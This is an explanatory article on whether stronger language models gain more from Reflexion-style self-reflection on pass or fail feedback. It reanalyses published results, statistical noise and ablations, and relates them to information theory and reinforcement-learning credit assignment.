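# Why stronger language models gain more from self-reflection on pass or fail feedback

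## Learning from pass or fail results, and the claim about model size

In research on language models, self-reflection is text in which a model explains why its attempt at a task failed and what to change, which it then reads on its next attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which a model tries a task, learns whether it passed or failed, writes a self-reflection if it failed, and tries again with that text in its prompt. Several strong models did better with this method and one weaker model did not, so the researchers concluded that the ability to improve this way comes with strength and size. This conclusion is hard to check because a model given a second try will sometimes succeed for reasons unrelated to what it wrote.

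### Language models and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. Training sets its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how the model turns an input (the prompt) into an output. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which is in the billions. These definitions are standard, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives similar ones.

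In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only while that text is in the prompt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual example, in which the user puts a few solved problems before a new one and the model answers the new one in the same way.

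Reinforcement learning trains a learner through rewards and penalties. The learner follows a policy, its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far. Here the language model is the policy. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of reasoning, actions and observations, and the reward is a number that scores it. A sparse reward arrives only at the end. In *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on training agents for long tasks, the reward r_t is 0 at every step t before the last, so the return of the whole trajectory, R(τ), depends only on the final outcome. Pass or fail feedback, also called binary reward, is the simplest case because it shows only whether the attempt succeeded.

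Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which step of an attempt caused its success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a model uses about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve a grade-school maths problem, while an agent that browses the web or edits code takes from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average run lasted about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a single wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such a run fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

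Common training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, which Zhang calls crude but workable for shorter trajectories. This can work because training averages over many attempts, and good steps appear more often in the successful ones. A model that reflects has only one or a few failed attempts, so it has to find the bad step by reading them.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion divides the work among three roles, and a language model can fill each of them. The Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory, τ_0. The Evaluator gives that trajectory a score, r_0. If the score marks a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection, sr_0. The program adds this text to a memory, resets the task and runs the Actor again with the memory in its prompt. The loop continues until the Evaluator accepts an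 attempt or the tries run out. Because prompts in 2023 had limited room, the memory keeps only the latest three reflections for household tasks and questions, and only the latest one for programming.

The model's parameters do not change in this loop, so any improvement from the reflections is in-context learning. Shinn and colleagues call it verbal reinforcement and liken the reflection to a gradient, which in ordinary training gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The comparison is loose, because a gradient is calculated from the training objective, whereas a reflection is the model's guess about its own mistake. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success. Reflexion also differs from in-context reinforcement learning, in which the prompt holds past attempts and their rewards, and the model improves over repeated attempts without needing a written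 diagnosis.

The Evaluator works differently for each task. For HotPotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". For household tasks, the simulator can signal only that a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that calls for a reflection when the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or when it has taken more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model as the judge. For programming, the model writes up to six unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The test results go into the next prompt.

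### The mug and the desk lamp

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the text simulator used for the household tasks. The agent types commands such as "go to desk 1" and gets back a sentence describing the result. If a command fails or changes nothing, the agent gets back only "Nothing happens", with no reason. One type of task is to examine an object under a lamp. To succeed, the agent must find the object, then locate a light source and turn it on while holding the object.

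Shinn and colleagues print one such task in full. The agent is in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe and other furniture, and has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It plans to find the mug first and then the lamp. It searches the drawers, finds a keychain in the sixth, and goes to desk 1, where the simulator lists a credit card, a desk lamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen and a pencil. The mug and the lamp are both there, and the agent picks up the mug.

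The model then writes that it must find a desk lamp, lists likely places, and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. Nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, and wrongly writes that it has found a desk lamp. It tries twice to use the lamp, gets the response "Nothing happens" both times, and the trial ends as a failure.

In the reflection, the model writes that it failed because of the search order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also writes that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it will go there, find the lamp, and then look for the mug. On the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp, and succeeds.

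The agent's actual mistake was to overlook the lamp on desk 1 and walk away from it. Shinn and colleagues present the example as a case of the agent recognising that it had searched in the wrong order, but on the second trial it still takes the mug before it touches the lamp, which is also the order the task's own rule suggests. The second trial probably succeeded because the model's note mentioned, almost in passing, where the lamp stood. The note was therefore useful even though its diagnosis was wrong, so a success on the next attempt is weak evidence that a model has understood its failure.

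A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compares Reflexion and later methods with plain retrying. In it, Bai, Miao and colleagues observe that a failed trajectory "does not determine a unique repair". In one of their examples, a shopping task, two agents share the same failed first attempt. The agent with a reflection in its prompt is still failing on the sixth attempt, while the agent with no memory of the failure tries a different product and succeeds on the second.

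The mug example also shows how much information a model can have even when the feedback is only pass or fail. The verdict was one word, but the trajectory held the contents of both desks and three replies of "Nothing happens". In question answering, the model can have far less. In another printed example, it has to name the profession that John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster have in common. It answers "novelist and screenwriter" without looking anything up, and the verdict is "incorrect". On the second trial it answers "novelist", which passes. In the printed reflection, the model attributes the failure to a false assumption that the two men had the same profession. They do share a profession, and the first answer failed only because it added "screenwriter".

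### Three settings under one name

Much of the literature uses "self-correction" both for self-reflection on pass or fail feedback and for experiments that give the model different information after its first attempt. Three settings need separate names.

Intrinsic self-correction is revision with no outside signal of whether the answer is right. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and answered again. The model has to assess whether its first answer is wrong, and it may replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

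With pass or fail feedback, the model knows when its attempt has failed and has to find out why. Huang and colleagues class Reflexion as one such method because it depends on "oracle labels", or verdicts based on the known answer. In their test on 1,319 grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when labels determined whether it revised an answer. Without labels, two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy to 74.7%. Part of that gap does not come from diagnosing errors, because labels also stop the model from revising correct answers. For the same reason, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that gains with outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

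Rich feedback, such as an error message, a failing test or a critique, gives information about what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training with such feedback, contrasts the single number per attempt that most current training on code and maths relies on with runtime errors and judges' comments, which explain a failure.

Surveys tend to classify feedback by whether it comes from outside the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) groups reference answers, search engines and code executors together as "external information", and lists Reflexion among the methods that use reference answers. That grouping is sensible for asking whether a model can correct itself without help. For the claim about model size, the important difference is how much the feedback tells the model about what went wrong, and the grouping hides it.

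In the benchmark *DecompGym* (2026), language models design algorithms that split large optimisation problems into smaller ones. After some failures, the model gets a judge's explanation of the defect. After others, it learns only that the solution's objective value missed its target. Reflection helps mostly with the explained failures. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solves 78 of 81 problems with reflection and 61 without. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures are mostly missed targets, solves 75 with reflection and 76 without. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but a model's gain from reflection can depend on which failures it makes as well as on how well it reflects.

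### What the claim says

An appendix to *Reflexion* claims that "the ability to specify self-corrections is an emergent quality of stronger, larger models". The claim applies most naturally to pass or fail feedback, where the model must supply the whole diagnosis, but the evidence comes from two settings. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues told three OpenAI models only whether their answers were correct, and all three improved. They tested starchat-beta, an open model for code, on programming problems, where the prompt contains unit test results, and it gained nothing. GPT-4 did gain on the same programming benchmark, so there is a real contrast between a strong model and a weak one, but only under this richer feedback. Every model tested with pass or fail feedback improved. In the programming setup, each model also writes its own tests, so a weak model may write bad tests and then base its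 reflections on bad information.

The word "specify" limits the claim to writing down a correction, which is a different skill from carrying one out. "Stronger" and "larger" are also different properties, though they often go together. Wei and colleagues note that developers have scaled models by computation, parameters and amount of training data, and that none of these alone captures scale. They compare two Google DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar computation in training, and both score well above chance on a broad test of academic subjects. The appendix to *Reflexion* lists its models by name, without parameter counts, so it can support a claim about stronger models more easily than one about larger models.

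"Emergent" is the least precise of the three. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as the definition most used in academic work. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs. Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until it is applied to a large enough model. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In their data, it beat ordinary prompting only at around 10^23 training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Self-reflection is a similar kind of technique, so the precedent is fair, although Wei and colleagues also say that the threshold is not fixed and that better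 training data can lower it.

People also use the word loosely for anything that improves with size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. Shinn and colleagues do not say which meaning they intend. One model with no gain and a few with gains would fit a threshold and a gradual slope equally well. Telling the two apart requires measuring models of many sizes, preferably from one family. Even then, a strict pass or fail score can make steady progress look like a jump.

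### The proposed reason and its rivals

Larger or stronger models would be expected to gain more because a pass or fail result carries very little information, so nearly everything useful in a reflection has to come from the model. It has to read a long record, identify the wrong step, work out what would have been right, and put this in a form that changes the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues name credit assignment as the main difficulty in writing useful reflections, and they expected the method to improve as models did. If this explanation is right, the advantage of stronger models should be largest when the feedback is least informative and should shrink when an error message or critique supplies some of the missing information.

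At least four other explanations would produce a similar pattern of results.

The gain may come from extra attempts, since a stronger model is more likely to solve a task on any new try. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models did at least as well with resampling, which draws each attempt independently of earlier ones, as with any method that showed them their own failed programs.

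A stronger model's errors may be easier to fix. For example, it may make a careless slip where a weaker model lacks the necessary knowledge. Easier errors would raise the stronger model's repair rate (the share of initially failed tasks that a later attempt solves) even if its reflections were no better.

Weaker models may imitate their earlier attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models it tested became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the transcript.

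The difference may come from training, because small models can learn the skill too. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) trained two small models on their own corrections until they could improve their answers to questions without outside help.

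## The Reflexion results across models

The claim about stronger, larger models rests on two small tables in an appendix to Shinn and colleagues' 2023 paper. One covers starchat-beta on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model solved 26% of them both with and without Reflexion. Each figure is an average over eight runs with a standard deviation below half a percentage point, so one unlucky run can't explain the lack of improvement. The other table covers the three OpenAI models on 100 HotPotQA questions.

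### Three OpenAI models on HotPotQA

Shinn and colleagues tested each model in two kinds of agent. One used chain-of-thought prompting and received the relevant Wikipedia passages with the question, so it only had to reason over them. The other used ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and had to search Wikipedia for the passages. Agents with Reflexion gave up on a question after three failures in a row.

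| Agent | Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with Reflexion | Points gained | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% | 17 | 43% |
| Chain-of-thought | gpt-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% | 14 | 33% |
| Chain-of-thought | gpt-4 | 68% | 80% | 12 | 38% |
| ReAct | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 25 | 36% |
| ReAct | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% | 12 | 16% |
| ReAct | gpt-4 | 39% | 51% | 12 | 20% |

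The accuracies come from the appendix, and the last two columns are calculated from them. With ReAct, for example, GPT-4 failed 61 questions and Reflexion corrected 12 of them, a repair rate of 20%.

GPT-4 gained the fewest points with chain-of-thought and tied for the fewest with ReAct, and its repair rate ranked second of three both times. If stronger models gained more, it should have led on both measures. Text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, had the largest gains in every comparison.

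The other two models are also hard to rank. Gpt-3.5-turbo is newer than text-davinci-003 but scored slightly lower at baseline with both agents. If the models are ranked by baseline score, the ReAct gain rises from 12 points to 25, then falls back to 12. Ranking them by size is even harder because, as *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) points out, the published literature does not fully describe how large they are.

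A test of 100 questions can show that a model improved, but it is a poor basis for comparing how much different models improved. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measured the noise in comparisons between prompting methods on maths questions. Scaled to 100 questions, its margin of error is about 3 to 8 percentage points either way. All six gains in the table exceed that, but the difference between two models' gains is noisier because it combines the errors of both.

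Repair rates are even noisier because they depend only on the failures. For GPT-4 with ReAct, 12 repairs out of 61 give a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 31%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, 12 out of 74 give roughly 10% to 26%, which overlaps most of GPT-4's range. With chain-of-thought, the largest difference between two repair rates is 10 percentage points, and it would have to be more than 20 to stand out from chance. Only text-davinci-003's lead with ReAct looks larger than chance would usually produce, and its lead over GPT-4 is only barely large enough. The table therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 has an advantage, though it doesn't rule out a modest one.

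Shinn and colleagues also let the baseline agents retry their failed questions, and report that these agents solved none of them. If that holds generally, extra attempts alone cannot explain the HotPotQA gains. The result is surprising, though, because the agents ran at a setting that makes a model's answers vary from one try to the next.

### Points gained and repair rate

Points gained and the share of failures repaired can rank models in opposite orders. A model that already solves most tasks has few points left to gain, so comparing points favours models that start low. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had them reflect on the ones they got wrong. Each model saw the correct answer while writing its reflection, and a program then blanked out the answer, so the feedback was richer than pass or fail. When the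 reflection explained the error, Llama 2 7B gained 16 points and GPT-4 gained 9, but Llama repaired only 23% of its failures while GPT-4 repaired 42%.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compares model sizes more closely. Arimbur ran each model's programs on the benchmark's own tests and returned the error message, allowing up to four repairs with no separate written reflection. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 10.4, but the 8B model fixed about 30% of its failures while the 70B model fixed about 61%. The two models come from different releases, so training as well as size may explain the difference.

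The repair rate is the better measure of a model's ability to correct mistakes, because it doesn't penalize a good first attempt. However, each model fails on a different set of problems, so the failures still aren't comparable. The repair rate is also misleading when the method breaks answers that were originally right. This can happen in programming, but not on HotPotQA, where the agent retries only after a verdict of "incorrect".

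### Why the starchat-beta result is not a clean test

On HumanEval, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%, fixing a net total of just over half its failures. Starchat-beta fixed essentially none, so GPT-4 gained more whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a share of failures fixed. It is much less clear that starchat-beta failed to improve because it reflected poorly, since the unit tests it wrote itself determined whether it tried again.

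A bad test can pass a wrong program, which ends the loop before the model reflects, or fail a correct one, which makes the model explain an error that doesn't exist. Even with good tests, starchat-beta may have written poor reflections, or written good ones and then failed to apply them. It may also have got the format wrong. The required output is only the body of the function, with the first line indented by four spaces, so a model that adds a chatty sentence can fail even if it understood the bug. Shinn and colleagues report only final accuracy for starchat-beta, which isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

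Shinn and colleagues report that on HumanEval in Python, only 1.4% of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests were wrong. On MBPP, another collection of basic programming problems, the figure was 16.3%, and Reflexion lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. They attribute this drop to the false positives.

That can only be part of the explanation. When a wrong first program passes a bad test, the final answer would have been wrong without Reflexion too. Apart from random variation between runs, Reflexion can only score below the baseline if it breaks programs that were correct. In the same table, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed GPT-4's tests were actually correct, as were 40% on HumanEval. GPT-4 was therefore often reflecting on mistakes it had not made, which could lead it to break correct programs. A model that solves only a quarter of HumanEval probably writes worse tests than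 GPT-4.

Mirzaei found an extreme case in which the loop never started. He ran Reflexion on maths problems with no outside signal, so the model had to judge its own answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all 300 of its answers correct and never retried, so its Reflexion score was the score of a single attempt. Starchat-beta scored the same with and without Reflexion, as one would expect if its tests rarely flagged a failure, but Shinn and colleagues do not report how often it retried.

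Arimbur's result for Llama 3.1 8B also suggests that small size was not the only problem. That model gained almost 10 points on the same benchmark when it was given real tests and error messages. This is not a direct replication, because Llama 3.1 8B is newer than starchat-beta and solved 67% of the problems on its first attempt. But it shows that a fairly small model can correct its programs when it doesn't also have to write the tests.

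### What the written reflection adds

Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones help, and ran GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already right and went on to make harmful edits. When it had tests but did not reflect, it saw compiler errors and failed tests but solved no more problems than before. Taken at face value, this result means GPT-4 needed the written explanation to use an error message to fix its program.

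However, the rise from 60% to 68% is only four of the 50 problems. Even if Reflexion fixed four and broke none, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lack of gain without reflection also doesn't hold generally. All seven models that Arimbur tested in Python improved from error messages without first writing a separate reflection.

A second ablation is more relevant to pass or fail feedback. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with a chain-of-thought agent that had its most recent attempt in its prompt but no reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points. Both agents had the record of the failure and only the explanation differed, so this is the best evidence in the paper that the explanation itself helps. But the gain is only eight questions out of 100, and without a breakdown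 by model, the result can't show whether stronger models write more useful explanations.

One of the printed examples shows that a retry may succeed with little help from the explanation. The question asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first counts six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, and its answer, Doherty, is marked incorrect. Because the question has only two possible answers, that feedback is enough to identify the right one. On the second trial, the model counts seven bands for each, yet concludes that Craig has been in more, and passes.

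The household tasks in ALFWorld produced the largest improvement in the main experiments. The Reflexion agent, running on GPT-3, completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, which Shinn and colleagues put at 22 percentage points above the ReAct baseline. The baseline agent also restarted after failures but stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the Reflexion agent's ability to spot an early mistake in a long record and plan around it, and to remember over several trials which drawers and shelves it has searched. Keeping track of searched drawers takes much less insight than diagnosing a faulty plan, which may help explain why a model older than GPT-4 did so well here.

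Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a requested product. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping tasks and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. They also found its reflections on failed attempts unhelpful, and they think the task requires more varied exploration than Reflexion produces. The shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly, whereas loose queries work on Wikipedia, and ALFWorld lists the objects and places the agent can act on. A model can therefore benefit from reflection in one environment but not in another, so a single benchmark is weak evidence that a model has or lacks the ability to learn from reflection.

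### Weaker models in Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in the same month as Reflexion. It is a form of intrinsic self-correction in which a model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it. They tested the same three OpenAI models on seven tasks, and here the gains do rise with model strength. The simple average gain over the tasks is about 14 points for text-davinci-003, 18 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 25 for GPT-4.

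Most of this rise comes from tasks such as rewriting a dialogue reply, where people or GPT-4 judged which version they preferred. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's gain of 49 points means that the revised reply won 74.6% of comparisons and the original 25.4%. On maths problems, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points, and gpt-3.5-turbo's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The maths gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source could indicate that an answer was wrong. The Self-Refine averages are therefore evidence that stronger models are better at polishing text, which is a different skill from finding the cause of a failure.

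Madaan and colleagues also tried a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, which could write first answers but could not reliably produce feedback in the required format. When they supplied the feedback themselves, either correct or written in advance, Vicuna often still failed to revise its answer, and instead repeated its earlier output or generated a made-up conversation. They suspect that its training on conversations left it poor at following a pattern from a few examples in the prompt.

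Vicuna failed even when someone else had done the diagnosis, so better reflections alone would not have helped it. Although this result is often read as a second case of a small model that cannot reflect, the more likely problem is following instructions, which depends on training as well as size. *RefineBench* (2025) reports a similar exception among newer models. Explicit guidance on what to fix greatly improved most of them, but not the smaller ones.

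Other weak models failed at the earlier step of writing feedback. In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023), for example, Flan-T5 had to say who "him" refers to in a sentence about a designer who asked a janitor to clean a room. Asked why its answer was wrong, the model replied only that the designer had asked him to clean the room. In *Democratizing LLMs* (2023), one round of Self-Refine lowered the average score of Airoboros-7B by 1.6 points. The model lost at least 10 points in maths and coding but gained almost 13 in general knowledge.

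### Later tests of Reflexion on models of different strength

The best later support for the claim comes from *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024). They ran Reflexion on ScienceWorld, again with ReAct as the baseline. ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 kinds of science task, such as melting a substance or testing whether an object conducts electricity. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for completed subtasks, so it carries more information than pass or fail.

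| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Points gained | Tasks on which Reflexion scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 1.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 2.8 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 11 of 30 |

Stronger models gained more, both in points and as a share of the points they had left to win. The last column, counted from the task-by-task results, shows that Reflexion lowered scores on many tasks, most often for the smallest model. On one conductivity task, Llama's score fell from 52.4 to 9.2. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different developer. Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, since Reflexion had up to four rounds in which to improve.

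Lippmann and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds reflections on successful steps and makes them available during the attempt. With it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.5, a gain of 12 points over ReAct, compared with about one point from Reflexion. When they restricted the method to reflections on failures, Llama's score fell to 24.6. This suggests that the small model can use reflective text, and that its difficulty lies more in learning from failures alone.

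Mirzaei found that smaller models did not benefit more from reflection as their size increased when they had no outside signal. Because the 1.5-billion-parameter model never retried on its own, he also built a variant that forces three rounds of reflection and revision, and ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On two maths benchmarks, the forced version never beat a single ordinary attempt by the same model. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 1.4 points lower on one benchmark and 3.4 lower on the other. The models received no pass verdict that would have stopped them from revising correct answers, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with pass or fail feedback.

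All of these models are far behind the strongest ones of 2026, which still differ widely in how much they learn from their own attempts. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), models played board games and NetHack, a long dungeon game, and reviewed their games between rounds. They could save notes and tools for later games. In the board games they also received feedback on the quality of their moves, which is richer than pass or fail feedback. Over 20 rounds on the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to about 73% on games it could not study, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to about 37%. Several other models barely changed.

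A model's starting performance predicted these gains poorly. Across chess, Go and Hex combined, GPT-5.6 Sol started behind Claude Opus 4.8 and finished ahead. But in NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's roughly tripled.

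## How much a pass or fail result tells a model

Stronger models may gain more from self-reflection because pass or fail feedback gives them so little information. Information theory can measure how much a result tells a model about whether it failed, but to reflect, the model also needs to know why.

### The information in one verdict

The less an observer expects an outcome, the more information it carries. Seeing something that had probability q gives −log2(q) bits, and one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Suppose a model passes a certain kind of task with probability p, and knows this. A failure then carries −log2(1−p) bits and a pass carries −log2(p). The average over many attempts is the entropy of the outcome:

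H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p)

| Chance of passing | Bits in a failure | Bits in a pass | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a 10% success rate, the outcome carries 0.47 bits on average, but most of that comes from the rare passes. A model reflects only after a failure, so it gets only 0.15 bits from the result. Researchers who train models on binary rewards use the same formula to choose tasks. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a task the model passes in four of eight attempts yields one bit per attempt, compared with 0.54 bits for a task it passes once in eight.

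The table also shows that a failure carries more information for a strong model than for a weak one. A model that passes 90% of the time gets 3.3 bits from a failure, because a failure is unlikely. That could be a small advantage, but only if those bits help to identify the cause of the failure.

The entropy of a pass or fail result is only an upper limit on what the result can reveal about anything else. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for labels that compare two options. If the label doesn't depend on which option is better, it can be a fair coin flip, which has maximum entropy but carries no information about quality. A pass or fail verdict is usually more reliable than that, but how much it reveals about the right answer depends on the task. When the only options are Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, "incorrect" identifies the right answer, but for a long solution it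 rules out very few of the possibilities.

### One wrong step in ten

If a ten-step solution fails because exactly one step is wrong, a model with no idea which step it is gives each a probability of 10%. Its uncertainty is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, and if it guesses, it finds the error 10% of the time.

A second model reads the same solution and assigns 70% probability to the step that is wrong, spreading the other 30% evenly over the remaining nine. Its remaining uncertainty is 1.8 bits. If it picks a step at random according to these probabilities, it finds the error 70% of the time.

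Both models got the same verdict and the same record of the attempt, so the 1.5-bit difference comes from what each had already learned, including how to read the record. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 56 can tell that a step giving 54 is wrong, but to a model that hasn't, all ten steps look equally plausible.

The difference matters more if the models can keep retrying. Suppose blaming the right step always leads to a successful fix, and each further failure rules out one step. The first model then needs 5.5 retries on average, and the second needs 1.4.

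The example is easier than the usual case because it assumes that the verdict is correct, that only one step is wrong, that the model has this information, and that fixing the step is enough. In a real solution, an early mistake often spoils later steps, and there may be several ways to repair it, as Bai and colleagues point out. Sometimes the whole plan is bad, and the failure can't be traced to a single step.

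A model can also have low uncertainty and be wrong. A third model might put 70% on a step that is fine and spread the rest evenly. It too has 1.8 bits of uncertainty, but it picks the faulty step only about 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Strength helps in this example only if it makes the model more accurate as well as more confident.

### From a failure to a repair

Finding the wrong step is only the start. Shinn and colleagues describe the ideal case as a model that infers that one action, a_i, led to the bad actions after it, and then writes down a different action, a_i′, to take next time. Besides credit assignment, they name a second difficulty, which is writing a summary that the model can act on. The next attempt must then carry out the advice. The chance of a repair through reflection is therefore a product:

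P(repair through reflection) = P(find the cause) × P(state a usable lesson, given the cause) × P(act on it successfully, given the lesson)

Each factor can fail separately. In the Self-Refine experiments, Vicuna-13B often failed at the last one even when the researchers supplied the feedback. Because the factors multiply, a modest advantage at each stage can produce a large one overall, which is relevant to whether the ability has a threshold.

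A model can also pass on its next attempt without any of this. It may simply have better luck, or its note may contain a useful detail alongside a wrong diagnosis, as in the mug example. So the overall repair rate is

P(repair) = c + (1 − c) × q

where c is the product above and q is the chance of passing when the chain breaks somewhere.

Because of q, a model's repair rate can overstate how well it diagnoses its failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds the cause 70% of the time and succeeds at each of the other two stages 80% of the time. Then c is 45%, and if q is 20%, the model repairs 56% of its failures. An otherwise identical model that finds the cause only 10% of the time has a c of 6% but still repairs 25% of its failures, about three quarters of them without relying on a correct diagnosis.

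Resampling gives only a rough estimate of q, because a misleading reflection can lower q below the success rate of a fresh attempt, and a lucky detail can raise it above that rate.

### How training uses the same signal

Reinforcement learning faces the same credit assignment problem and handles it differently. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, the model makes a group of G attempts at one task. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, and its advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens, is

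A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the group from the attempt's reward; other versions also rescale the result. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so every token in a passing attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25. In the ten-step example, the nine correct steps would get the same −0.25 as the wrong one.

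If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens to 43% of groups at a 10% success rate and 92% at a 1% success rate. But a model that reflects can write something useful after a single failure, provided it can work out what went wrong.

The number of attempts that training needs depends on how good the model already is. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model passes a fraction ε of its attempts, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, for simplified language models, the number of rewards needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer when the starting model is hardly better than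 chance, and that rewarding each step avoids this exponential growth.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes using a sparse reward to train models to produce a particular quotation. Models that had already learned the quotation soon produced it reliably, but a model that almost never produced it did not learn to.

A pass or fail result gives a model little information, at most one bit per attempt. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits in total. In that study, training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model.

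Training on so few bits can still produce large gains. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because all of those bits concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. It adds that such training works only when the model is already close to succeeding. The argument is speculative, but it suggests a parallel with reflection. In both cases, the pass or fail result helps a model choose among things it can already do, so a more capable model benefits more.

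Long attempts may make the problem worse. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models processes with many stages and proves that the information linking a stage to the final outcome shrinks by a constant factor with every later stage. If that factor is 0.85, about 20% of the information remains for a stage ten from the end, and 0.15% for one forty from the end.

Other theorists find a much smaller penalty. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) concludes that judging only outcomes is not inherently harder statistically than judging each step, as long as the data cover the relevant situations well. For learning from a fixed set of past attempts, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds a penalty of one extra factor of the attempt's length. Emadi argues that the results disagree because good coverage becomes exponentially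 harder to get as the process lengthens.

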